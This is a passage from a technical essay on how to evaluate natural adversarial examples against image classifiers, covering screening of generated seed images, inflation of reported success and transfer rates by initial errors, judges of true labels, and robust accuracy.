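        add (z, x, o, F(x), "unsuitable picture") to log
    else if F(x) differs from y:
        add (z, x, o, F(x), "natural adversarial example") to log
    else:
        add (z, x) to seeds

for each (z, x) in seeds:
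    regenerate x from the saved noise; stop if F(x) differs from y
    x' = result of the attack that starts from x
    count a success if F(x') differs from y, O(x') = y, and x' looks realistic
    otherwise count a failure

report successes / n, together with the log
```

Viewers should name the class before they learn the prediction. Someone who knows that the classifier returned "cauliflower" may start to see a cauliflower in an odd head of broccoli. The computer can still run F first, as long as the viewers don't see the result.

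Running F first also lets a researcher who needs only seeds show viewers fewer images, just those with F(x) = y. In the invented batch of 1,000 images, viewers would check 820 and still catch the 10 that show the wrong thing. But nobody would look at the other 180, so the researcher couldn't use the log to tell the classifier's errors from the generator's failures.

Readers can see from the log how selective the screening was. A set of 20 seeds might have come from 22 images or from 200. If it came from 200, an attack that works on those seeds may be working on unusually clear pictures.

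### What screening costs

Let r be the share of draws that pass both checks. If every picture of the class looks realistic, then r = (1 − q) · (1 − a), in the notation used for the initial error rate. The invented batch has 810 sound seeds in 1,000, so r = 0.81.

Each accepted seed takes 1/r draws on average, so 20 seeds need about 22 draws at r = 0.9 and 40 at r = 0.5. A researcher who generates a fixed batch in advance needs 25 images at r = 0.9 and 51 at r = 0.5 for a 95% chance of at least 20 accepted seeds.

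Screening adds little computation to the attack. Lin and colleagues needed about a minute and 22 GB of graphics memory per run, because each of the 20 optimisation steps generates a new image and traces a gradient back through the sampler. A screening draw generates one image and needs no gradient. Even at r = 0.5, the two draws per seed should add less than a tenth to the run's computation.

Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 images to choose the classes and about 4,000 in the attack, which had 200 runs of 20 steps. Researchers who already know which classes they want can skip the first 10,000 and estimate r from the draws they make anyway.

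Human time is likely to be the larger requirement. At r = 0.81, getting 20 seeds takes about 25 pictures. If five people judge each picture, they make about 125 judgements before the first attack.

### Who decides the true label

Lin and colleagues judged the images themselves. This is quick, and choosing unambiguous classes makes it easier, but they don't report how accurate their judgments were. Researchers who judge their own results also know the prompt and have an interest in the outcome. Mixing seeds with attacked images and hiding the predictions would reduce the risk of bias.

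In a study by Song and colleagues, crowd workers labeled handwritten digits with 99.6% accuracy by majority vote. The researchers chose digits and faces because these are less ambiguous for workers than clothing or photographs of ten kinds of object. Majority voting therefore works on an easy task, but its accuracy on ImageNet classes could be much lower.

A majority vote corrects mistakes that workers make independently. If each of five workers is right 90% of the time, at least three are right 99% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, this falls to 84%. Voting helps much less when everyone lacks the same knowledge, since five people who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart may all choose the more famous one. Collins and colleagues note that untrained viewers often don't know the finer ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, and they limited their user study to 148 easily recognised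 classes.

A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text, could replace some of the human work. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models judge whether an image follows its prompt. For a prompt describing three dogs, a language model writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", the vision-language model answers it, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. The verdict agreed with human labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an earlier method that estimates how likely an image is to contain what a text describes.

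Both figures are poor for a yes-or-no question, where random guessing would agree half the time. But the prompts were deliberately difficult, with requirements such as exact numbers of objects or long passages of text. Checking whether a picture shows broccoli is much easier. VQAScore reached 84% on prompts about the colours of objects, and newer models may be more accurate.

Hayes and colleagues also found that, for some kinds of error, the judge did worse when it was given the original prompt, because it became more likely to say that the image matched. For screening, it is therefore safer to ask "What is the main object in this picture?" than "Is this broccoli?"

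| Judge | Material | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues themselves | ten clear ImageNet classes | no accuracy figure |
| Five crowd workers, majority vote (Song and colleagues) | ordinary handwritten digits | 99.6% match with known labels |
| Automatic filter (Dünkel and colleagues) | hand-labelled generated images | removed 88% of off-class images and 12% of good ones |
| Vision-language model with a language model (Hayes and colleagues) | difficult prompts | 67.4% agreement with people |
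| VQAScore (Hayes and colleagues) | difficult prompts | 57.7% agreement with people |

How accurate the judge must be depends on which images it sorts. In the invented batch, the classifier gives the prompt label to 820 images, of which 10 show the wrong thing. A judge that correctly sorts 88% of both the good and the bad images would keep about 714 of these, and about 1 of those kept (0.2%) would be wrong. Among the 180 images on which the classifier disagrees with the prompt, the same judge would keep about 105, of which about 8 (8%) would be wrong. If the judge were right 67.4% of the time, 0.6% of the images kept from the first group and 24% of those kept from the second would be wrong.

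An imperfect judge may therefore be good enough for choosing seeds, because the classifier has already excluded most of the wrong pictures. Its main drawback there is that it discards good ones. However, the same judge could seriously damage the log of natural adversarial examples.

This calculation assumes that the judge and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. If both accept a blue square as a stop sign, the second check doesn't filter out the image. Another network trained on ImageNet is therefore a bad choice of judge, and people should at least inspect a random sample of the images an automatic judge accepts.

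### Attacking the same image that passed

Screening is useful only if the attack starts from the image that passed. If the sampler adds fresh noise, the researcher must therefore save that noise along with z, or save the state of the random number generator. Running F again on the first image of each attack takes very little compute and would reveal if the attack had started from a different image.

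Randomness can also come from the classifier. Some networks randomly switch off some of their parts during training, and if this continues after training, the same image can receive different labels. The *FAQ* for Foolbox, a widely used library of attacks, lists non-deterministic models among the reasons a supposed adversarial example may later fail to fool the classifier.

According to the same page, a more common reason is that the user and the library evaluate the model differently, for example by using different preprocessing. The same problem can affect seeds. Lin and colleagues had to enlarge each image before classification, and programs compute the added pixels in slightly different ways. If the screening script and the attack use different methods, the classifier receives two different versions of the same seed.

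Saving an image also changes it. A generator typically outputs fractional pixel values, while an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, so rounding changes each value by up to 1/510 of the full range. JPEG compression usually changes the values more. The researcher should classify both the unrounded image, from which the attack starts, and the saved file, which other people will test. The final image should also be classified before and after saving, because an error that disappears on saving is of little use to anyone who has only the file.

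### Seeds that only just pass

A seed passes if the prompt label gets the highest score, even if it wins by very little. The margin measures how clear the win is:

margin(x) = p_F(y | x) − max over k ≠ y of p_F(k | x)

A seed image with a predicted probability of 41% for "broccoli" and 40% for "cauliflower" has a margin of 0.01. Almost any change to such an image could alter the prediction, so a successful attack on it is weak evidence that the attack is effective.

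One remedy is to require a minimum margin. But the success rate then depends on the chosen minimum, and a strict minimum removes many of the seeds on which the attack would have worked best. It seems better to keep all the seeds that pass, publish their margins, and add a control in which the researcher changes each seed by the same amount in a random direction.

Lin and colleagues already have most of what such a control needs. They randomly shifted the class word's embedding by up to about 0.025 per component, similar to the roughly 0.02 that their optimiser could move it. Running the ResNet-50 on images generated from the same seeds with randomly shifted embeddings would show how many predictions change without the gradient. If the random shift changed 2 of 20 predictions and the attack changed 9, roughly seven of the nine changes would be attributable to the gradient.

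The criterion for a correct prediction must be at least as strict in screening as in counting the attack's successes. Some ImageNet studies use top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores. A researcher who screens by top-5 and then counts top-1 errors will admit seeds on which "broccoli" came second, and these count as successes before the attack starts. Screening by top-1 and counting top-5 errors avoids this problem, because a class in first place is also among the first five.

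### Seeds for several classifiers

Researchers often make an image to fool one classifier and then test whether it also fools others. A second classifier may already mislabel a seed that the first labels correctly, and the final image will then look like a case of transfer even if the attack did nothing to cause the second classifier's error.

Song and colleagues took images they had made to fool one digit classifier, removed those that crowd workers had rejected, and tested the rest on several other classifiers. One of these misclassified 22.9% of the images, compared with 4.2% of ordinary test digits. Part of the increase may not come from the attack, because a classifier trained on real digits can be less accurate on generated ones. Separating the two effects would require running the second classifier on the seed images and counting transfer only where it labels the seed correctly.

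When a study uses many classifiers, there may be few seeds that all of them label correctly. Collins and colleagues tested nine classifiers. If each labelled 90% of the seeds correctly and their errors were independent, all nine would be right on 39% of the seeds. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same images, so the share should be higher. A researcher can also select seeds separately for each pair of classifiers. This discards fewer images, but each transfer rate is then measured on a slightly different set of seeds.

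### Screening when the attack guides the sampler

AdvDiff and NatADiff have no seed image, so the image to screen is the unguided twin. The researcher generates the twin first, checks it, and runs the attack only if the twin passes. Collins and colleagues needed about 103 seconds to make each NatADiff image on a fast graphics card. A twin should take less time because it needs no gradient from the classifier, and rejecting one avoids the time a full attack would take.

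Reproducing the conditions includes reproducing the noise added during sampling. In the ImageNet experiments, NatADiff ran each sampling step between timesteps 500 and 800 five times, adding new noise before each repeat. About 60 of the 200 steps fall in that range, so one image depends on roughly 240 random vectors besides the starting noise. The method also makes up to five attempts from the same starting noise and, as the published algorithm is written, draws the later noise anew for each one. Each attempt therefore has its own twin, unless the researcher resets the random number generator each time.

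The error rates Collins and colleagues report on clean photographs are the right baseline for attacks that edit those photographs. But NatADiff makes its pictures from noise, and the classifiers' error rates on unguided ones from Stable Diffusion 1.5 could be quite different.

### Checking the picture again after the attack

A valid seed image does not guarantee a valid final image, because the attack may change the object as well as the classifier's prediction. Some of SD-NAE's optimised images looked unnatural, including 24 of the 400 broccoli images (6%).

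Lin and colleagues argue that a few odd images do no harm, because a run needs only one natural-looking image that fools the classifier and usually produces one. This is reasonable only if someone inspects the image that fooled the classifier. An attack selects misclassified images, and odd images are probably easier to misclassify, so they may make up more than 6% of the apparent successes.

At high values of the mixing weight κ, some of NatADiff's pictures showed the wrong object alongside the prompted one, or only the wrong one. If the prompt was "tiger" but the picture shows only toilet paper, a classifier that returns "toilet paper" is correct.

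The automatic measurements gave no sign of this:

| Mixing weight κ | Average error rate, nine classifiers | Inception Score (higher is better) | Distance from ImageNet photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | 26.1 | 67.7 |
| 0.2 | 56.8% | 26.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 32.0 | 61.7 |

Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 because they had looked at the pictures and found neither problem at that setting. Someone who relied on these numbers would choose 0.5 instead.

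They then showed 60 of the resulting images to 22 people and asked whether each contained the requested class, the wrong class or neither. People chose the requested class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% and neither 2%. The combined 9% for the last two answers could be too low for ImageNet as a whole, because the question named the requested class, which may have encouraged people to find it, and the 148 classes were easy ones. Collins and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 10% that Dai and colleagues reported for AdvDiff on handwritten digits.

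An average can also hide a class on which the attack often fails. Song and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small perturbations, producing 1,000 misclassified images of each digit for each classifier. Workers recognised the requested digit in 87% and 89% of the images overall, but in 48% and 57% of the images of the digit 1. Every other digit reached at least 80%. Without checking the seeds, one can't tell whether the search spoiled the 1s or the GAN generated them badly from the start.

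Collins and colleagues point out that a real attacker could inspect the images and discard those that no longer show the class. Researchers can do the same, but they should count each discarded image as a failed run. Removing it from the total would inflate the success rate of an attack that often destroys the object.

### What attack software does with misclassified inputs

When the classifier already misclassifies an input, version 2 of Foolbox skips the attack and returns the unchanged input as an adversarial example at distance 0. If an attack runs and fails, the library returns no image and sets the distance to infinity.

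A script that counts every returned image as a success will therefore include inputs that the model misclassified from the start. The distances can be used to separate these inputs, as the sample code on PyPI's *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks* does. It prints the number of failed attacks and, on a separate line, the number of inputs "misclassified without perturbation".

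The same sample code also prints the median distance over all inputs, and the zeros pull it down. If 32 of 100 inputs are already misclassified, as in Dünkel and colleagues' first test of Stable Diffusion images, the median of all 100 distances is roughly the 25th percentile of the other 68. The classifier then appears less robust than it is on the images it gets right. Leaving out the zeros before computing the median corrects this.

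Foolbox 3 has an attack that tries up to 100 random noise samples by default. Its `check_trivial` option, which is on by default, makes it first check whether the original image is already adversarial. Users of other attacks should confirm how each one treats such images before counting its successes.

The *Attack Result API Reference* for TextAttack, a library for attacking text classifiers, lists skipped results separately from successful and failed ones. A successful result contains the original and the altered text, while a skipped one contains only the original. An input that the model already gets wrong fits naturally in the skipped category. This is safer than recording a distance of zero, because a script is less likely to count the input as a success by accident.

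No such check can establish the true label, because the software compares the prediction with whatever label the researcher supplies, which for a generated image is usually the prompt label. Images that don't match their prompt therefore cause the same confusion here as in the initial error rate. If an image generated from the prompt "broccoli" shows a cauliflower and the classifier predicts "broccoli", the library will treat the image as a valid seed and attack it. An attack that changes the prediction to "cauliflower" will then count as a success even though the new prediction is correct.

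## What screening does to the reported success rate

Suppose a researcher skips the screening, attacks every seed image and counts each misclassified result as a success. Let e be the initial error rate, and let s be the success rate on seeds that the target classifier F labels correctly. A share e of the runs has succeeded before the attack does anything. The attack then succeeds on a share s of the rest, so the reported rate is

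R = e + (1 − e) · s

The table below uses real values of s from the screened runs of Lin and colleagues to show the success rates the same attacks would have had on unscreened seeds. An e of 10% is the most their class filter allowed, and 32% is the rate Dünkel and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 2.0 with plain class names.

| What the attack changes | Screened seeds (s) | R if e = 10% | R if e = 32% |
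|---|---|---|---|
| Class word (SD-NAE) | 43.5% | 49.2% | 61.6% |
| Whole prompt encoding | 20% | 28% | 45.6% |
| Latent noise of a GAN | 14% | 22.6% | 41.5% |
| Latent noise of Stable Diffusion | 10% | 19% | 38.8% |
| Nothing | 0% | 10% | 32% |

Without screening, an attack that does nothing has a reported success rate of e, the fraction of seeds the classifier already gets wrong. The inflation, R − s, equals e · (1 − s), so it is largest for weak attacks. At e = 10%, it adds 5.7 percentage points to the success rate of SD-NAE, the class-word attack, and 9 points to that of the latent-noise attack. On screened seeds, SD-NAE succeeds 4.4 times as often as the latent-noise attack. Without screening, the ratio falls to 2.6 at e = 10% and to 1.6 at e = 32%.

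Misclassified seeds can do little to inflate the success rate of an attack that nearly always succeeds. Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiff fooled a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 99.8% of cases. Even if the model had misclassified 32% of the seeds from the start, the success rate on the remaining seeds, s, would still be 99.7%. But about a third of the successful images would then come from seeds the model already misclassified, which matters to anyone studying the attack's effect on images.

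A reader who knows e can undo the inflation:

s = (R − e) / (1 − e)

If the reported rate is 60%, s is 41% when e is 32% and 56% when e is 10%, so a rough guess at e leaves s uncertain. The value of e has to be measured with the same generator, prompts and classifier, since each affects it.

The formula assumes that F still mislabels every misclassified seed after the attack. If F then labels a share ρ of them correctly, the first term shrinks to e · (1 − ρ). The formula also assumes that any wrong label counts as a success. Stricter researchers may instead pick a wrong class at random and count only the images that F assigns to that class. With 1,000 classes, a seed that F already misclassifies will almost never have the chosen label, so the inflation nearly disappears. Many papers target a chosen class but count every misclassification as a success, which restores the inflation.

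### How precise the SD-NAE figures are

The 43.5% is 87 successes in 200 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 37% to 50%. Assuming 200 runs each, the same calculation gives 15% to 26% for the whole prompt encoding, 10% to 19% for the GAN and 7% to 15% for the latent noise of Stable Diffusion.

These intervals are too narrow, because 20 runs share each class and some classes are probably easier to attack than others. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ_c, where m is the number of runs per class and ρ_c is the correlation between runs of the same class. Lin and colleagues do not give success rates by class, so ρ_c is unknown. If ρ_c were 0.1, the variance would be 2.9 times as large and the interval for SD-NAE would extend from about 32% to 55%. The class word would still be clearly ahead, but the order of the other three would be much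 less certain.

If anything, the comparison favours the GAN, because Lin and colleagues reported its best result from various settings and counted some of its images as successes even though the images did not look very natural. But the generators differ as well as the search methods, so the gap between 14% and 43.5% doesn't show which difference matters more. The 10% for Stable Diffusion's latent noise is the cleaner comparison, since only the thing being optimised changes.

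Lin and colleagues call 43.5% a lower bound because they counted only images that showed the requested class. It is a lower bound on how often a run yields a natural adversarial example, but it could be too high as an estimate of how often the optimisation caused the error.

### Twenty chances in every run

A run counts as a success if F misclassifies the image at any of the 20 optimisation steps. Screening ensures that F classifies the first image correctly, but the attack then has 20 chances to produce an error, and some changes to an image will alter the prediction by accident.

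If each of the 20 images had the same independent chance p of an accidental error, a share 1 − (1 − p)^20 of the runs would succeed. A p of only 2.8% is enough to reach 43.5%. The first error in the successful runs would then come after 9.6 steps on average, close to the 9.66 that Lin and colleagues report. This agreement is weak evidence for accident, because many other patterns produce an average near 10, but it means that the timing of the errors can't rule accident out.

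Two things suggest that accident is not the whole explanation. Successive images in a run resemble each other, so a run has far fewer than 20 independent chances to succeed by accident. The latent-noise attack apparently also had 20 steps and succeeded in only 10% of runs, although those runs may have changed the pictures less.

The random-change control from the previous section would show how much the gradient contributes, provided that it follows each run step by step:

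1. For each of the 200 seeds, record how far the embedding of the class word has moved from its starting value at each of the 20 steps.
2. Starting again from the original embedding, choose a random direction and move along it by the recorded distances, generating an image at each one.
3. Classify the 20 images and count the seed if F misclassifies any of them.
4. Apply the same human check as in the attack, with the two kinds of image mixed together.

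The control has to move the embedding by the same distances measured in the attack. The learning rate only limits how far each component can move, and a control that moved every component by the maximum would change the embedding more than the attack did. A stricter control draws a new direction at each step, which makes the 20 images more varied and an accidental success more likely.

If the random changes fooled F on 15% of the seeds, the gradient would account for the remaining 28.5 points. Both procedures use the same seeds, so a researcher can also count the seeds on which only one succeeded, which is more precise than comparing two percentages.

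An attacker could more simply generate 20 fresh images and hope that F misclassifies one. This finds an error as often as an SD-NAE run if F misclassifies 2.8% of fresh images of the class. If F misclassifies 5%, it finds one 64% of the time, and it needs no gradient. The ten classes had passed a filter at 90% accuracy, so a 5% error rate is possible in some of them, though some of the apparent errors would be the generator's faults. Fresh sampling may work better than SD-NAE for someone who wants any misclassified picture of broccoli, but it can't replace SD-NAE when the aim is to alter a particular picture.

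Lin and colleagues selected both the classes and the seeds, so the reported 43.5% does not describe the generator's output as a whole. R is the share of all generated pictures that are already misclassified or can be made so. No values of e or s have been published for the 90 classes they left out.

### NatADiff's transfer table

Transfer rates are usually well below 100%, so they can be inflated more than success rates on the target classifier itself. Collins and colleagues published an unusually full set of transfer rates. They made 2,000 images with each version of their attack and with each of several other attacks, then ran nine classifiers on the results. One of the other attacks is adversarial classifier guidance (AdvClass), their version of AdvDiff's idea, run on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table below gives some of the error rates in per cent. Each generated image was aimed at a random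 wrong class, but any misclassification counts as an error.

| Images | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | ViT-H | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ("Clean") | 5.3 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Photographs perturbed to fool ResNet-50 | 99.4 | 11.8 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| AdvClass, guided by ResNet-50 | 99.6 | 35.0 | 32.1 | 25.8 | 30.8 |
| AdvClass, guided by Inception-v3 | 35.1 | 99.6 | 34.5 | 28.8 | 34.0 |
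| AdvClass, guided by ViT-H | 33.9 | 35.9 | 33.4 | 92.6 | 33.4 |

The "Clean" row describes photographs, so it is a baseline only for the perturbed photographs. Comparing the two shows that the perturbation hardly transferred. ResNet-152 went from 2.9% to 5.2%, and ViT-H did not get worse.

The AdvClass images have no such baseline. No table in the paper or its appendices includes images that Stable Diffusion made without adversarial guidance. The row with the mixing weight (μ in the paper) set to zero is not a substitute, because the classifier's gradient was still applied at full strength.

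In the AdvClass rows, whichever model guided the images, the other eight classifiers misclassified between 26% and 40% of them. ResNet-152 misclassified slightly fewer of the images made to fool ResNet-50 (32.1%) than of those made to fool ViT-H (33.4%). This is surprising because ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, while ViT-H has a quite different architecture, and one would expect a network to be more vulnerable to images made against a close relative.

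A high initial error rate would explain this. If these classifiers disagree with the prompt label on roughly 30% of ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, most of the errors counted as transfer were there before the attack. The prompt was just the class name, so ambiguous names such as "crane" would add to the count, and nobody checked the images before the error rates in the table were calculated. Dünkel and colleagues found a similar rate, 32%, for a ResNet-50, although they used a later version of the generator.

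Several other results in the paper fit this explanation. Collins and colleagues tested whether cropping, rotating and removing the colour from images before classification would undo the attacks. For AdvClass images guided by ResNet-50 with random targets, this cut ResNet-50's error rate from 99.6% to 35.2%. The error rates of the other eight classifiers, which had not been attacked, changed by at most two percentage points. After the treatment, ResNet-50 made about as many errors as the other eight, as if the treatment had removed a perturbation aimed at ResNet-50 and left a baseline error rate that all nine share.

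A test with weak guidance supports the same conclusion. Collins and colleagues ran NatADiff with a guidance strength of 20, compared with 50 or 100 in their main experiments. When ResNet-50 provided the guidance, it misclassified 38% of the images, and the other models misclassified between 26% and 38%. When ViT-H provided the guidance, it misclassified 30%, and the others between 24% and 34%. The targeted model therefore did hardly worse than the others. However, each figure is based on only 50 images, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and the joint prompt was still active.

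They also attacked classifiers for the Oxford Pets collection of cat and dog breeds. When another model provided the guidance, a ResNet-50 misclassified 35% and 28% of AdvClass images with random targets, while a vision transformer misclassified 20% and 22%. Here too the error rate depended more on the classifier being tested than on the one that had guided the images.

AdvDiff itself reports lower transfer rates, with a different generator. Dai and colleagues used a latent diffusion model that takes ImageNet's class number as its input, so no class name can be misread. Their images, made against a ResNet-50, fooled ResNet-152 20.5% of the time and Inception-v3 14.9% of the time, compared with 32.1% and 35.0% in the AdvClass row. When they ran AutoAttack, a standard pixel attack, on clean images from the same generator, two vision transformers misclassified only about 9% of the results. Unless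 AutoAttack repaired some errors, these transformers must have misclassified at most about 9% of the generator's unattacked images. A lower initial error rate would explain the lower transfer. But the two versions of the method also differ in their settings, and AdvClass leaves out the changes to the starting noise, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Genuine transfer could still explain part of the pattern. An adversarially trained Inception network misclassified 39.5% of the images when Inception-v3 provided the guidance, compared with about 34% when either of the other two models did. That difference of five or six percentage points looks like transfer between related models. Guidance during sampling might also produce changes that make images equally hard for all classifiers to label, but Collins and colleagues describe the changes AdvClass makes as a small perturbation, and small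 perturbations of photographs transferred poorly in the same table.

Anyone with the code could test the explanation by generating unguided twins of the AdvClass images, with the same noise and prompts, and running the nine classifiers on them. Error rates near 30% would mean that almost all of the apparent transfer was initial error, while rates near the 6% average for photographs would mean that the transfer was real. With 2,000 twins, the margin of error is about two percentage points. An AdvClass image took 13.5 seconds on average, so 2,000 twins, which need no gradient, should take less than 7.5 hours on the same graphics card. Human viewers could then label a sample of the misclassified twins to separate the classifiers' mistakes from the generator's.

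The answer would affect how the attacks compare. The next table gives s, calculated from the average error rate of the eight classifiers that did not guide the attack. The initial error rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images is assumed to be 30%, for illustration only. ACA is an attack that alters the content of an existing photograph. "Similar target" means the attack aims at the class whose name is closest in meaning to the prompt label, as measured by CLIP's text encoder.

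| Attack against ResNet-50 | Average error rate, eight other classifiers | Initial error rate | Implied success on correct seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA, from photographs | 49.6% | 5.7% (measured) | 47% |
| AdvClass, random target | 31.4% | 30% (assumed) | 2% |
| AdvClass, similar target | 38.9% | 30% (assumed) | 13% |
| NatADiff, random target | 51.8% | 30% (assumed) | 31% |
| NatADiff, similar target | 64.3% | 30% (assumed) | 49% |

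NatADiff would keep its lead over AdvClass, and that lead would grow in relative terms, but it would lose its lead over ACA. It would fall well behind ACA with random targets and be about level with it with similar targets. Collins and colleagues claim that NatADiff transfers much better than any attack they compared it with, but whether that holds against attacks on photographs depends on a number the paper does not report. The correction may be too harsh on NatADiff, because its images often differ visibly from their twins and some of the initial errors might not carry over to them.

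### What other papers report about their seeds

Papers in this literature often omit that row. *AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, describes an attack that can alter a photograph or generate an adversarial image from scratch. At each sampling step, the algorithm perturbs the image slightly to increase the classifier's error, and the diffusion model then removes whatever looks unnatural. The algorithm skips the perturbation if the classifier already misclassifies the current image, which saves computation and keeps the changes small. As a result, an image that the classifier would have misclassified anyway can receive no perturbation and still count as a success.

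The from-scratch test used portraits and a classifier that labels faces male or female. The attack succeeded 99.1% of the time, against 91.1% for the GAN method of Song and colleagues. The classifier was 97.3% accurate on real faces, but the comparison does not include its accuracy on generated faces before the attack. Screening would change success rates this high very little. It might change the image-quality scores more, because every unaltered picture in the batch makes the attack seem to degrade images less than it does.

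| Method | Are the seeds screened? | Error rate on unattacked generated images |
|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE (Lin and colleagues) | yes | zero for the seeds, at most 10% for each class |
| AdvDiff (Dai and colleagues) | no screening described | none |
| AdvDiffuser, from scratch (Chen and colleagues) | no, but the attack leaves misclassified images alone | none in the main results |
| NatADiff (Collins and colleagues) | no screening described | none, only a baseline for photographs |

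In AdvDiff's results, the column headed "Clean" contains values above 90%, all for attacked images tested on a classifier without a defence. A reader can easily mistake these figures for a baseline. Dai and colleagues compare the quality of attacked and unattacked images from the same generator, so they had the unattacked images and could have run a classifier on them with very little extra work.

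One of their transfer results can't be interpreted without that step. BEiT, a vision transformer, misclassified 78% to 82% of the images from every diffusion attack they tested, while another transformer, ViT-B, misclassified 17% to 36% of the same images. BEiT may be unusually vulnerable, or it may have misclassified most of the generator's images even before any attack, perhaps because of an error in how the images were prepared for it. The result is also in doubt because the supplement gives BEiT's error rate for one of these attacks as 38.6%, while the main paper gives 78.0%.

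Haque, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*, report a misclassification rate of 79% for a later attack, which they claim is a large improvement over SD-NAE. Their method first changes the embedding of the class word, as SD-NAE does, and then adds a bounded perturbation to the pixels of the finished image. They write that the initial image is expected to be correctly classified, which is weaker than requiring it.

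Unscreened seeds alone could hardly explain the improvement. If the true success rate were 43.5%, the classifier would have to misclassify 63% of the seeds before the attack for the reported rate to reach 79%. The pixel perturbation is a more likely cause, since such attacks almost always succeed on an undefended classifier. But the perturbed images are no longer natural adversarial examples, so the two rates measure different things.

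Haque and colleagues also criticise SD-NAE's images, which in their examples drift from the requested class as the number of steps grows. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*. When the gradient passes through the entire sampling process, the optimiser can succeed by making the generator draw something that no longer matches the prompt, and the classifier may then be right about the image. However, both papers promote a competing method, and in Lin and colleagues' own count the share of odd broccoli images did not rise.

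A human check of the final images can change a comparison between attacks considerably. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out attacked digits that had turned into another digit. They flagged 425 of 1,000 images from the GAN method and 102 of 1,000 from AdvDiff. On one digit classifier, the reported success rates were 88.5% for the GAN method and 94.2% for AdvDiff. If the flagged shares were the same among the successful attacks, excluding flagged images lowers these rates to about 51% and 85% and widens the gap from about six points to 34.

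From a chosen step onwards, the method of Hu and colleagues runs an ordinary sampling process alongside the adversarial one and limits how far the two may diverge. Every attacked image therefore has an unattacked counterpart, and classifying the counterparts would give a baseline error rate with little extra computation. This baseline would be particularly useful because the attack stops early when the classifier already appears likely to fail. Like AdvDiffuser, the method therefore does the least work on images that were already close to being misclassified.

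### Robust accuracy

Researchers who evaluate classifiers often report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. An image that it got wrong from the start counts against it. To survive, an image has to be correct at first, which happens with probability 1 − e, and then withstand the attack, with probability 1 − s. Therefore

robust accuracy = (1 − e) · (1 − s) = 1 − R

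The inflated success rate, R, is thus the complement of robust accuracy, which is a valid measure. R is misleading only when someone attributes all of it to the attack. A company that wants to know how often its classifier will be right under attack needs robust accuracy, because both kinds of error affect its users. To compare how well two attacks overturn correct predictions, a researcher needs s.

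The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images that AdvDiffuser had generated from scratch and compared it with an existing classifier trained on small pixel perturbations. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after the attack to accuracy before it.

| Attack | Training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success on correct images |
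|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | generated images | 61.2% | 22.8% | 62.7% |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | pixel perturbations | 90.2% | 33.4% | 63.0% |
| Changes of colour | generated images | 61.2% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Changes of colour | pixel perturbations | 90.2% | 38.0% | 57.9% |

Under the pixel attack, the existing classifier's robust accuracy is more than ten points higher, but only because it is more accurate on unattacked images. The attack overturns the same share of correct predictions for both classifiers. Under the colour attack, the existing classifier's robust accuracy is again higher, even though the attack overturns a clearly larger share of its correct predictions.

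A low s does not make the new classifier better, since it gets almost 40% of ordinary images wrong. The images it gets right may also be the easiest ones, where an attack on any classifier would fail. The accuracy before the attack should therefore be reported with s, and readers can calculate the robust accuracy from the two.

Confusing attack success rate with the accuracy that remains after an attack can reverse a result. Another table in the same paper has the caption "Attack success rates" and lists 9.81% for AdvDiffuser and 83.01% for a competing attack on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. If these were success rates, AdvDiffuser would be by far the weaker attack. They are almost certainly remaining accuracies, because the paper claims success rates close to 100% and the table also gives the classifier's known robust accuracy for comparison.

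On photographs, only the classifier's own mistakes lower its robust accuracy, apart from occasional wrong labels in the collection, but on generated images the generator's mistakes can lower it too. In the invented batch of 1,000 images, the classifier gives the prompt label to 820. An attack that changes half of these labels leaves 410, a robust accuracy of 41%. Among the 920 images that show the class, the classifier labels 810 correctly before the attack and 405 after it, which is 44%. The three-point difference comes from the images that don't show the class, and it would be larger with a generator that misses the class more often.

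## Using the misclassified images as a test set

Screening rejects the images that the target classifier gets wrong, because they would inflate an attack's success rate. Once people have confirmed their true labels, the rejected images form a test set on which that classifier always fails, and which researchers can use to check whether other classifiers fail too.

### ImageNet-A: filtered photographs

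Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs. They chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that any confusion among them would be a serious mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". Then they worked in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, a website where users post and label pictures of wildlife, and from Flickr and DuckDuckGo.
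2. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of every photograph, and deleted it if either network was right on any crop or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, because a few common ones would otherwise have dominated the set.
4. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear pictures that showed only one of them.

The dragonfly class started with 81,413 photographs. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452. The students chose 80 of these, though they could have found hundreds more with more time. The whole set has 7,500 photographs and took several months to build.

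The first filter kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs, but that isn't the networks' error rate. The filter deletes many photographs that the networks misclassify on most crops, and some of the photographs it keeps have a wrong label or show no clear dragonfly.

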